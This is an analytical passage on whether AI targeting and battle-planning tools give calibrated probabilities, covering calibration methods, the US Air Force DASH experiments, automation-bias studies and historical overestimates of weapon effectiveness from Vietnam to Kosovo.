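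A language model can produce a percentage in two ways, and each needs its own test. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, using the same softmax function as an image classifier, so a tester can read off the probability it gave to answer B in a multiple-choice question. A user can also ask for a probability, and the model writes "80%" in its reply. The probability it assigns to the characters "80%" measures how likely it was to write them, which need not be related to whether a strike has an 80% chance of succeeding.

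*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tests calibration in a small open model, Llama3-8B. The researchers trained it further on easy school science questions using EUA-Cal, a method meant to preserve the model's uncertainty. They then tested it on harder science questions, science questions from another collection and common-sense questions, and report that calibration remained effective on the unfamiliar questions. In similar tests on progressively degraded photographs, EUA-Cal had lower calibration error than most competing methods at every level of degradation.

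These results show that training can affect how well calibration carries over to new subjects. They are weak evidence about the models in targeting software, which are much larger and answer open questions. With an answer key, a tester can score thousands of replies to school science questions in minutes, but scoring a forecast about a strike requires knowing what happened on the ground.

Missing information needs a different test, in which the model gets the same case with and without a particular fact. A good model should not always lower its estimate when a fact is removed. In the launcher example, the chance of a kill was 0.83 with a 5-minute-old report and 0.33 with a 60-minute-old one. If half of all reports are of each age, a calibrated model that does not know the age should estimate 0.58, the average of the two. Removing the date should therefore lower the estimate for a fresh report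 and raise it for an old one. The estimates should also vary less from case to case, because the model has less information to tell the cases apart.

Why the fact is missing also matters. If undated reports tend to be old, with four in five of them 60 minutes old, the right estimate is 0.43. A test should therefore compare the model's new estimate with observed results for cases missing the same fact, not just count how often the estimate goes down.

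### Recalibration

The simplest correction leaves the model alone and adjusts its scores. In temperature scaling, analysts divide every internal score by the same number T before applying the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

They choose T so that the percentages fit a set of labelled images kept out of training. With T = 2, the launcher's probability falls from 0.91 to 0.70. The categories stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change.

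Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, compared temperature scaling with two other methods on MSTAR, using networks trained on 10% to 100% of the available images. Temperature scaling gave the best calibration throughout. The other two methods, which replace scores with hit rates estimated from labelled data, improved calibration little and sometimes worsened it. One of them was extremely sensitive to its settings. With 10% of the training images, changing one assumption reduced its ECE from 0.30 to 0.06. An analyst without suitable labelled images could not have known which setting to choose.

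All such corrections depend on labelled images that resemble those the model will process in use. Suppose a network shows 0.91 for launchers but is right 70% of the time in testing, and setting T = 2 lowers the displayed figure to 0.70. In new terrain, the network produces the same internal scores but is right 25% of the time. The corrected display still shows 0.70, which overstates accuracy by 45 points, compared with 66 without the correction.

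*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) demonstrates this loss of calibration in a simple setting. The researchers calibrated a network on digits from two collections and tested it on a third. The calibration error on the new digits was 16.2 percentage points. A related measure, calculated separately for each digit, rose from 0.39 on the familiar collections to 3.14 on the new one. Switching to a new collection was enough to undo the calibration, even though recognising digits is much easier than recognising vehicles from the air.

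Some methods adapt the correction using information about the new conditions. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes these methods as of limited use when the shifts are varied and unknown in advance, as they often are in war. It proposes filtering fine detail out of the training images so that the network relies less on patterns that merely happen to appear with a category. This can help when a shift mainly affects fine detail, but a deceptive background may well remain after filtering.

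Good calibration is also less useful if analysts achieve it by making every estimate vaguer. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes software that helps an aircraft land by locating points in camera images, with a margin of error for each. The paper suggests widening the margins by about 20% to make them fully calibrated on the validation images. It also warns that predictions can be well calibrated but inaccurate if the stated uncertainty is very large. A targeting system could likewise state its margin of error correctly but only narrow a launcher's location to a whole neighbourhood.

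### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the outputs of several models. If three networks give an object probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 of being a launcher, the average is 0.78, and their disagreement is a reason for caution. If each prediction is scored by the penalty −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct answer, the ensemble's penalty can never be greater than the average of the individual penalties. If the object is a launcher, the three networks have an average penalty of 0.33, while the ensemble's is 0.25.

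The guarantee covers only this comparison with the members' average performance, so the ensemble can still be poorly calibrated. Networks trained on the same desert images may make the same mistakes in a forest, and their average will then be as overconfident as they are.

Combining different sensors should make shared mistakes less likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) tests this with colour and infrared cameras that watch for drones. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.082 for infrared alone and 0.057 for colour alone. Combining them gave between 0.055 and 0.057, practically the same as colour alone. Even these low values need careful interpretation, because most of the test images contained a drone. A program that always reported "drone, 95%" would have an ECE of zero on a test in which 95%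 of images contained one, and 0.45 on a test in which half did.

The drone detector does not count a camera's failure to find a drone as evidence that the sky is empty, so the combined system is less likely to report that no drone is present. The researchers defend this as the right behaviour for safety, and it may be for air defence, where a missed drone can be deadly. In software that selects targets for attack, the same rule would leave more false detections in the list of targets.

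### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose analysts want a rate of 90% and have 99 labelled images that the model has not trained on.

1. For each image, they record one minus the share that the model gave to the correct category.
2. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.85.
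3. For each new image, they keep every category with a share of at least 0.15.

An object with shares of 0.60 for launcher, 0.30 for truck and 0.10 for tank gets the set "launcher or truck". If the new images come from the same source as the 99 images, the sets will contain the right category at least 90% of the time on average. This holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one. A poor model produces larger sets. A planner may find these useless but will not mistake them for certainty.

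The 90% is an average over all images. If 95% of vehicles are trucks and 5% are launchers, sets that contain the right answer for 93% of the trucks and 33% of the launchers still reach 90% overall. Analysts can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each category, but they then need enough labelled examples of even the rare ones. No set can contain the right answer for an object whose category is not on the list.

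The guarantee also stops holding when the images come from a different source. A network that classifies 96.8% of the calibration images correctly, as Shaya's did on its training scenes, can easily reach 90% with sets that contain one category. If its accuracy then falls to 22.8% on the new images and it still produces sets of one, at most 22.8% of those sets will contain the correct category.

### Abstention and checks on fresh images

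A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low and pass the image to a person. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.90 keeps the average error among accepted answers to at most 10%. If they are not, the error can be higher. In the 100-image example, only the 60 images in the top bin would meet the threshold. The system would get 48 of them right, which would raise accuracy from 74% to 80%, but the 20% error rate would still be double the maximum expected from calibrated scores. Analysts would have to examine the other 40 images themselves.

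Abstention also requires a score that separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration alone does not provide. In the drone study, the combined uncertainty estimate was well calibrated but was not the system's best indicator of failure. A threshold gives little protection after a shift like the one in Simpson's test, because the wrong answers have high scores.

None of these methods can show from the scores alone that the scores still match the hit rate. Someone has to compare fresh predictions with the truth, which *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* proposes doing continuously. A very large drop in accuracy takes few comparisons to detect. Suppose analysts check five detections with a stated confidence of 0.90 and stop using the model if two or fewer are correct. If the true hit rate is still 90%, they will stop by mistake less than 1% of the time. If it has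 fallen to 25%, they will catch the drop about 90% of the time. A drop to 60% takes more checks to detect. If analysts check 20 detections and stop at 15 or fewer correct, they will catch the drop about 95% of the time and stop by mistake about 4% of the time.

These figures assume the detections are independent, so five frames of the same truck count as one. The detections also have to come from the new terrain and sensor, and the analysts need a reliable way to find out what each detected object is.

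## Experiments with AI planning tools and the people who use them

People may follow, correct or ignore even a well-calibrated estimate. US Air Force experiments comparing plans written by software with plans written by staff show that software can work far faster, but they do not show how often its plans would have destroyed their targets. Other researchers have varied the on-screen advice people receive and recorded whether their decisions changed. Their results conflict on whether people rely on machines too much or too little.

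### The first two DASH experiments

The Air Force runs a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event, software teams build tools for part of a battle manager's job, and serving personnel try them in a simulated battle. Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, so they often have to decide quickly which unit should deal with which target.

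In the first experiment, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force claimed the software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Practice could explain part of that gain, since people usually work faster the second time. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

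DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for an identified target, using tools built by six companies and one military team. Staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software therefore produced 400 times as many plans per minute and finished its set 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a third figure, 16 times faster, in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

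These figures don't include the time people need to check the software's plans. At a hypothetical one minute per plan, checking all ten would take ten minutes, and most of the advantage would disappear. Staff could instead check plans one at a time and stop at the first that works. If 70% of the plans work, they would check 1.4 on average, so the software would still save a lot of time.

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An operator can't read 300 plans in a few minutes and so depends on the software's ranking, but the software tends to overrate the plan it ranks first.

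Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the programme, gave the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A weapon-effect figure can be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a bomb has a kill probability of 0.90 in clear weather but always misses if cloud blocks its sensor. If there is a 50% chance that cloud will block the sensor, the kill probability is 0.45, but software that ignores the weather will still show 0.90.

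Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the necessary checks. The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" but gives no error rate for the staff. It reports that one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The higher figure is weaker evidence because it is an estimate for a corrected program.

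The final demonstrations compared staff working alone with staff using the tools, which is the right comparison for a decision-support system. But the eight-second time and the accuracy claim both describe the software's performance. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that the task took about ten minutes without the tools and much less with them. The official account doesn't include how often the assisted teams chose a valid plan.

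### The 97% result in DASH-3

DASH-3 followed in September 2025 with broader problems, such as planning an air strike, redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account by Deb Henley of the host wing's public affairs office, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

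Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) names the judges or explains what made a plan viable. Neither reports how many plans the judges assessed or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. If the judges knew, their expectations could have influenced their decisions for or against the software's plans.

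If each plan simply passed or failed, the best tool must have been judged on at least 29 plans, because no smaller number gives a rate that rounds to 97%. If 28 of 29 independent plans passed, the 95% interval for the tool's true rate would be 83% to 99%. Several plans for the same problem are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

The comparison is also between the best AI tool and typical human performance. If the tools from all seven teams each had a true rate of 90% and the judges assessed 29 independent plans from each, the top score would average about 97%, purely because it was selected after scoring. The Air Force didn't publish the average for all the tools or the best human team's result, so a like-for-like comparison isn't possible.

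But picking the best of the seven tools cannot explain the whole gap. If all seven had been no better than the staff, with a true rate of 48%, the best would have scored about 60% on the same number of plans. Unless the judging favoured the software, at least one tool probably outperformed the staff on these problems.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The staff also had to work with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally use.

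Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the staff often forgot or misremembered details under pressure. The developers of the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use. The 97% therefore reflects their preparation as well as the software. As new intelligence arrived in a real operation, somebody would have to prepare it in the same way.

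Those documents included the probability that each weapon would defeat a given target. The tools used these probabilities as inputs, so the experiment didn't test whether the probabilities were right. A plan for the earlier launcher strike could count as viable even though its displayed kill probability was 0.90 and its true chance of success was about 0.33. Nobody carried out any of the DASH-3 plans, so there were no results to compare with the predictions.

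The experiment was also a weak test of whether the tools had overcome the weather problem seen in DASH-2, because the simulation could not fully include weather and the organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (the false or irrelevant outputs that language models sometimes produce), but a plan with no invented facts can still use the wrong sensor for the conditions.

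According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's model, writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If each step were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, and no later step corrected an earlier mistake, all 13 would be right only 67% of the time. In practice, later steps may correct earlier mistakes or add to them, so the steps need testing together.

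### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026, the Air Force began testing tools for successive planning steps together in an experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how one tool recommended possible actions against a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means for each action, and a third added the supporting forces needed to carry it out. The tools came from different teams, and an Air Force Research Laboratory program passed data between them. Getting them to work together was a technical achievement, but Henley gives no figures on the viability of their combined output.

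One captain said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task, and that it could now complete five or six in the same time. By then the team also had a week's practice. Ohlund said that the data analysis was not finished but that early trends were similar to previous results, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

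The operators also acted as expert evaluators and gave immediate feedback to developers sitting behind them. This is a good way to improve software, and the laboratory's lead for the experiment reported a remarkable increase in the number and quality of plans during the second week. But people who helped shape a tool aren't independent judges of it. In a stricter test, new operators would use the finished software on new problems, and other experts would judge the plans without knowing who or what wrote them.

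Another DASH round followed in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the laboratory measured crews with and without the companies' software and showed them the results of each trial in real time. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement while the crews were working. Henley gives no figures for speed or viability.

Ohlund wants future experiments to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real command decisions, but experts may disagree more about which plans are acceptable. A viability percentage would then depend even more on who judged the plans, so the Air Force would need to publish how often the judges agreed.

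### What happens when people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't warn them. The published results of the DASH experiments don't include the most direct measure of this bias, which would be how often operators accepted an unworkable plan.

The table shows why this number matters, assuming that operators accept every workable plan and catch four in five of the unworkable ones they check.

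| Share of software's plans that work | Do operators check? | Unworkable share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | 8% |
| 97% | Yes | 0.6% |
| 97% | No | 3% |
| 70% | No | 30% |

An operator who stops checking a very accurate tool still accepts fewer unworkable plans than one who carefully checks a poor tool, so relying on the accurate tool may be reasonable while it stays accurate. The danger is that the tool becomes less accurate in an unfamiliar situation after the operator has stopped checking it (last row).

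Operators' trust in the tools grew during DASH-3, according to Henley. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", plans that were a good start but needed more work. The figure is her impression of how complete the plans were, not a probability of success. In DASH-2, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident in their decisions. Such reasons can help them notice bad plans, but a convincing reason can also make a bad plan harder to reject. The published results don't show which happened more often.

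### An experiment with trainee officers

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues directly tested whether AI advice changed decisions to shoot. Their article in the *Australian Army Journal*, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, reports a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers from all services at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Most were in their third year, and almost half had completed a course in military ethics.

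Each participant played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon and had to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, showing an unknown person. They fired by clicking a mouse, and the rules allowed them to do so only after positively identifying hostile intent. In one series of clips the person carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone.

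Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong labels, and the rest had none. The labels imitated the output of object-recognition software. Because the researchers chose the labels, they could compare decisions in otherwise identical scenes.

The labels had no statistically significant effect in either series, at higher or lower video resolution. What the person was carrying made a large difference in the first series. If the published estimates come from a logit model, the usual choice for such data, they imply the following shares of correct decisions with the other conditions at their midpoint.

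| Clips | Person has a rifle or gun | Person has a camera or phone |
|---|---|---|
| First series, higher resolution | 93% | 29% |
| First series, lower resolution | 82% | 14% |
| Second series, higher resolution | 96% | 94% |
| Second series, lower resolution | 98% | 87% |

On this reading, participants in the first series shot at most of the people holding cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes but had no detectable effect. In the second series, participants were already right so often that correct labels could hardly have improved their results, although wrong labels could have made them worse.

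Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes more than an unfamiliar technology. They also note that they had warned participants beforehand that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. Because every participant received this warning, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The experiment found no significant effect of the labels, but it may have been too small to detect one. For the higher-resolution camera clips, the 95% interval for the label effect is compatible with correct labels producing between 22% and 38% correct decisions, compared with 29% at the midpoint. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, the experiment would have needed about 1,400 independent decisions with labels and 1,400 without, but it produced at most 972 in total.

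The labels identified objects but didn't recommend shooting or show a percentage, and the participants were trainees making simulated decisions about one person at a time. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how an officer would respond to a kill probability of 90%.

### A survey experiment in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a different result from an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then could change their answer after seeing advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst.

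Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most knowledge. The difficulty of the task also affected how much participants relied on AI.

The large sample could reveal patterns that an experiment with 81 people could easily miss. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and they faced no consequences for wrong answers. Horowitz and Kahn also couldn't randomly assign how much people knew about AI. People who know more about AI may differ in other ways, such as education, so the pattern doesn't prove that teaching officers about AI would reduce automation bias.

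### How a displayed percentage affects decisions

Research on displayed confidence comes mostly from civilian tasks. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues compared AI advice whose stated confidence was too high, too low or about right. People relied too much on the overconfident AI and too little on the underconfident one, and they found it hard to notice that the stated confidence was wrong. Telling them it was wrong reduced over-reliance but also made them distrust the AI and reject good advice.

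A warning that a tool is overconfident may therefore do little good unless users also learn how to adjust its estimates. If its 90% estimates have proved right only 70% of the time in recent tests, an officer can plan on 70%. But an officer who knows only that the figure is "unreliable" has to guess how much to correct it, and may ignore it altogether.

A displayed percentage can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and that this effect could persist after the AI's involvement ended. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct weakened the effect. In targeting, such feedback often arrives late or not at all, so the effect could last longer there, though the experiment didn't test this.

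How an AI system words its answers also affects how much people trust them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right. The same change could help with tools that explain their recommendations in prose, but only if the internal confidence is reliable.

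Another option is to show several possible answers, as conformal prediction does. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested this with people labelling images in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. For easy images, sets of possible answers helped no more than a single best answer or a fixed-length list, and sometimes less. They helped somewhat more for images unlike those the model was trained on, especially when the sets were small. A planner might therefore benefit more from seeing "launcher or truck" in new terrain than in familiar conditions.

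None of these display experiments tested officers choosing strikes by kill probability. An officer shown "60% to 95%" instead of "90%" might ask for another look at the target, or might plan on 95%.

### Why the results might conflict

One possible explanation is that the Australian participants could watch the person for themselves, while a battle manager reading a plan usually can't see whether cloud will block a weapon's sensor. Nobody can see a kill probability by looking at a target, so people may depend more on the software for it. But Horowitz and Kahn's participants also had something to identify for themselves, and advice still influenced some of them, so a direct view of the scene is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

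Workload and time pressure may also matter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that stressful situations can affect automation bias. The trainee gunners had only about 20 seconds per clip, but watching one scene was their only task. The battle managers in the DASH experiments had to handle many tasks at once, which leaves less time for checking. It's plausible that this makes them accept more bad plans, but this is still conjecture because the Air Force hasn't published how often they did so at different workloads.

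An experienced officer may spot a bad plan sooner, but may also reject a good one because it is unfamiliar. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle-management programmes, argues for narrow uses of AI because operators then have a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like and can check it.

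The DASH experiments show how hard that condition can be to meet. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, and that tools were valuable because they suggested options he wouldn't have considered. But he is also least able to check those options, so if Cropsey is right, the risk of over-reliance is greatest on the unfamiliar problems where the software helps most.

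In a DARPA test, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone. One pilot's reaction is weak evidence about pilots in general. There are also accounts of operators approving machine-made targets with little checking. These come from real wars, where the pressures are greater but researchers can't control what each operator sees.

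The warning given to the Australian trainees would be the easiest of these explanations to test. Researchers could repeat the experiment, warning half of the participants that the labels might be wrong and telling the other half how accurate the labels had been in testing. They could also hide the video from some participants and give others a second task. Until someone does this with trained officers, it will remain unclear which conditions lead people to ignore advice and which lead them to accept it too easily.

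## Predicted and achieved results in past wars

Past wars, unlike the Air Force's planning experiments, make it possible to compare predicted effects with real ones. The comparison is seldom exact, because armed forces rarely kept both a forecast and a reliable count of the results. In four well-documented cases between 1965 and 1999, test results or early official claims were far higher than the results investigators could later confirm. All four predate machine learning in targeting, so they are evidence about test-based estimates and combat records, not about AI.

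### Radar-guided missiles over Vietnam

When American fighters entered combat over North Vietnam in 1965, their main long-range weapon was the Sparrow, a missile that homes on radar energy reflected by its target. The F-4 Phantom carried it and at first had no built-in gun. Some senior officers saw no need for one. Frederick Blesse, a fighter pilot, recalled that William Momyer, who later ran the Air Force's requirements office, told him "all the missiles work" when he warned that one might fail.

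A 1956 Air Force evaluation of another guided missile, the Falcon, put the chance of a hit at 0.25 for one missile and 0.578 for a salvo of three. The salvo figure matches what you get by assuming that each missile's chance of hitting is independent of the others. In tests of the radar-guided version that year, only seven of 48 missiles intercepted their targets.

By 1968 the Navy was worried enough to order a full review under Captain Frank Ault. Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969) covers almost 600 missiles of all types that Navy and Air Force pilots had fired in about 560 engagements. The pilots achieved about one kill for every ten attempts. For the Sparrow, Ault's team broke success down into steps and compared three settings.

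| Chance that | Tests of new missiles | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's missile-control system and the missile both work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| The missile fires when the pilot pulls the trigger | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| The crew uses it correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| The fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| All of these happen | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The 0.57 figure comes from the 1968 review, so it isn't a pre-war forecast. But a planner who used it as the chance of success in combat would have overestimated that chance by a factor of more than four. For two missiles that succeed or fail independently, the planner would have put the chance of at least one success at 0.82, when it was actually 0.24.

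Most of the decline happened before any enemy was involved. Ordinary crews firing at practice targets in the United States succeeded 23% of the time, mainly because the control systems on their aircraft were much less reliable than those in the production tests. Ault's team concluded that those tests did not adequately simulate "the 'real world' in which the system must perform".

The largest further drop in combat was in the factor for the crew's use of the missile, from 0.96 to 0.68. The crews were only partly to blame. Engineers had designed the system to attack large bombers that flew high and did not manoeuvre, but pilots over Vietnam were shooting at small fighters that turned hard at low altitude. Many fired when the missile could not reach the target, and the cockpit had no good display of the missile's limits. The Sparrow also needed about 5.2 seconds to get ready and launch, during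 which a fighter at 500 knots covers 1.3 km.

Higby (2005), in *Promise and Reality*, a paper for the US Air War College, gives a longer record for radar-guided missiles, mostly Sparrows.

| US campaign | Missiles fired | Kills | Kills per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1965–68 | 321 | 26 | 8% |
| Vietnam, 1971–73 | 276 | 30 | 11% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 88 | 24 | 27% |

The Sparrow had improved by 1991, but so had the conditions for using it. Radar aircraft gave pilots a much better picture of the sky, and Iraqi pilots took no evasive action after a fighter's radar had locked on to them. The 27% kill rate therefore partly reflects how badly the Iraqis flew. Air Force F-15Cs got 23 kills from 67 Sparrows, a rate of 34%, while Navy and Marine fighters got one from 21, or 5%. The combined rate of 27% would have been a poor estimate for either group.

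Counts by different authors also disagree. *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, an article from the Washington think tank CSBA, gives almost the same rates for Vietnam but 51% for 1991. Pilots would have had to fire only about 47 missiles for Higby's 24 kills to give 51%. Counting hits instead of kills, or engagements instead of missiles, could explain part of the difference.

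### Patriot's success rate in 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired 40 modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia, according to GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive on the war. US Patriot batteries tried to shoot them down. A year later, the Army's project manager for Patriot claimed success against more than 80% of the Scuds engaged in Saudi Arabia and more than 50% of those engaged in Israel, or about 70% overall.

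The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, traced that claim to two documents. Davis (1992) testified in *Operation Desert Storm* that neither supported it. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls to keep itself informed. In several entries, Patriot crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched. The other was an Army laboratory's draft report based on the work of one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia. The engineer reached the impact sites days or weeks after the impacts, when people had often already filled the craters and removed the debris. The report covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements.

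The draft counted a warhead as destroyed in the air unless someone had found damage on the ground. Some units hadn't looked for damage, so missing records were counted as kills. Software can make a similar error when it treats a blank air-defence field as meaning there are no air defences.

A thorough search could have misled the Army too, because some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up in flight and left warheads that failed to explode. If 30% of Scuds would have failed this way anyway, and the Army counted every unexploded warhead as a success, a battery that never hit anything would still appear to succeed 30% of the time. To measure Patriot's effect, the Army needed to compare the Scuds that Patriot engaged with those it didn't.

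The rate also depended on the definition of success. The project manager counted as successes Scuds that Patriot had knocked off course and out of the protected area, while an Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. Crews usually fired two Patriots at each Scud, so a 70% success rate per engagement would mean a rate of about 45% per missile, if the two missiles succeeded or failed independently.

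The Army then revised its method and claimed to have destroyed the warhead in 52% of engagements. GAO's September 1992 audit, *Operation Desert Storm*, found strong evidence of a destroyed target, such as Patriot fragments embedded in a Scud, in only about 9% of engagements. In another 16%, the evidence was weaker, such as radar data that showed a Patriot passing close to its target. The 9% is not an estimate of Patriot's success rate, because the Army had not collected performance data during the war and the remaining engagements may include successes that left no trace.

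Professor Theodore Postol studied about 140 television videos of the engagements and argued that Patriot had destroyed no warheads. The experts consulted for GAO (1992) considered such footage unreliable for counting hits and misses, partly because of its poor image quality and lack of depth. In video shot at 30 frames a second, a Scud travelling at 6,500 feet per second moves more than 200 feet between frames. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish either 70% or zero.

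Patriot was used in conditions its designers had not planned for. They had prepared it for Soviet missiles that flew at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second, but the Iraqi version flew at 6,500 to 7,200. The Army and its contractor adapted the software in less than a week. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a software fault also made tracking less accurate the longer a battery ran. A test on a freshly started battery would have shown almost no error. The battery at Dhahran had run for more than 100 hours when it looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky. That Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

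### The hunt for Scud launchers

While Patriot crews tried to stop the Scud missiles, aircraft searched the Iraqi desert for the trucks that launched them. American commanders announced during the war that they had destroyed 30 fixed and 16 mobile launchers, according to Time. Aircrews reported striking about 100 mobile launchers. The US government's *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, cited in GulfLINK's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, later concluded that most, and possibly all, of the objects they struck were decoys, other vehicles or things that looked like Scuds on sensors.

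UN inspectors who worked in Iraq after the war found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any mobile launchers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. Iraq denied losing any and said it had scrapped the launchers that the UN did not destroy. After 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, by the magazine's count, the lack of evidence makes a large number of kills hard to believe, though it doesn't prove that every attack failed.

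Aircrews had trouble finding launchers even when they knew roughly where to look. They saw 42 Scud launches from the air but could see the target well enough to attack in only eight cases, according to PBS's published extract from the survey. If their bombs had a kill probability of 0.90 when aimed at a real launcher, the chance of a kill after a crew saw a launch would have been at most 0.90 × 8/42, or about 0.17. It would have been lower if some of the eight targets were not launchers. A launcher could also move five miles in ten minutes, so a crew that arrived ten minutes after a launch might have to search almost 80 square miles.

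The hunt may still have reduced Scud launches. Iraq fired about five a day in the first ten days and one a day in the remaining 33, and GulfLINK attributes the decline to the hunt. Crews that fear an attack may hide for longer and fire less often even if no bomb hits them, so the decline does not show that the claimed launchers were destroyed. Iraq may also have been saving missiles, and the launch rate alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

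### Tanks and decoys in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslav forces in Kosovo for 78 days in 1999. When the campaign ended, NATO officials claimed to have disabled 150 of about 400 tanks there. By July General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, had cut the figure to 110, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). In September he announced 93 successful strikes, a total that now included self-propelled guns as well as tanks.

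By then, a NATO team of 35 experts had visited 429 locations in Kosovo, interviewed witnesses and checked 181 reports of strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent reported the team's results.

| Result of the investigation | Reports |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle found on site | 26 |
| Judged a hit from several other sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report of the same hit | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
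| Decoy | 9 |

Removing the duplicates leaves 162 reports. NATO accepted 57% of them as hits, and wrecks support 16%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how many of the 67 hits that NATO accepted without a wreck were real.

NATO's explanation was that armies clear the battlefield, and that Serb forces had removed damaged vehicles to repair them or strip them for parts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) adds that the ground survey could examine only the equipment still in Kosovo, which is a fair reason not to treat 26 as the total. But a critic claimed in a letter to the magazine that the team had found support for only 77 kills, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 multiple hits as separate kills.

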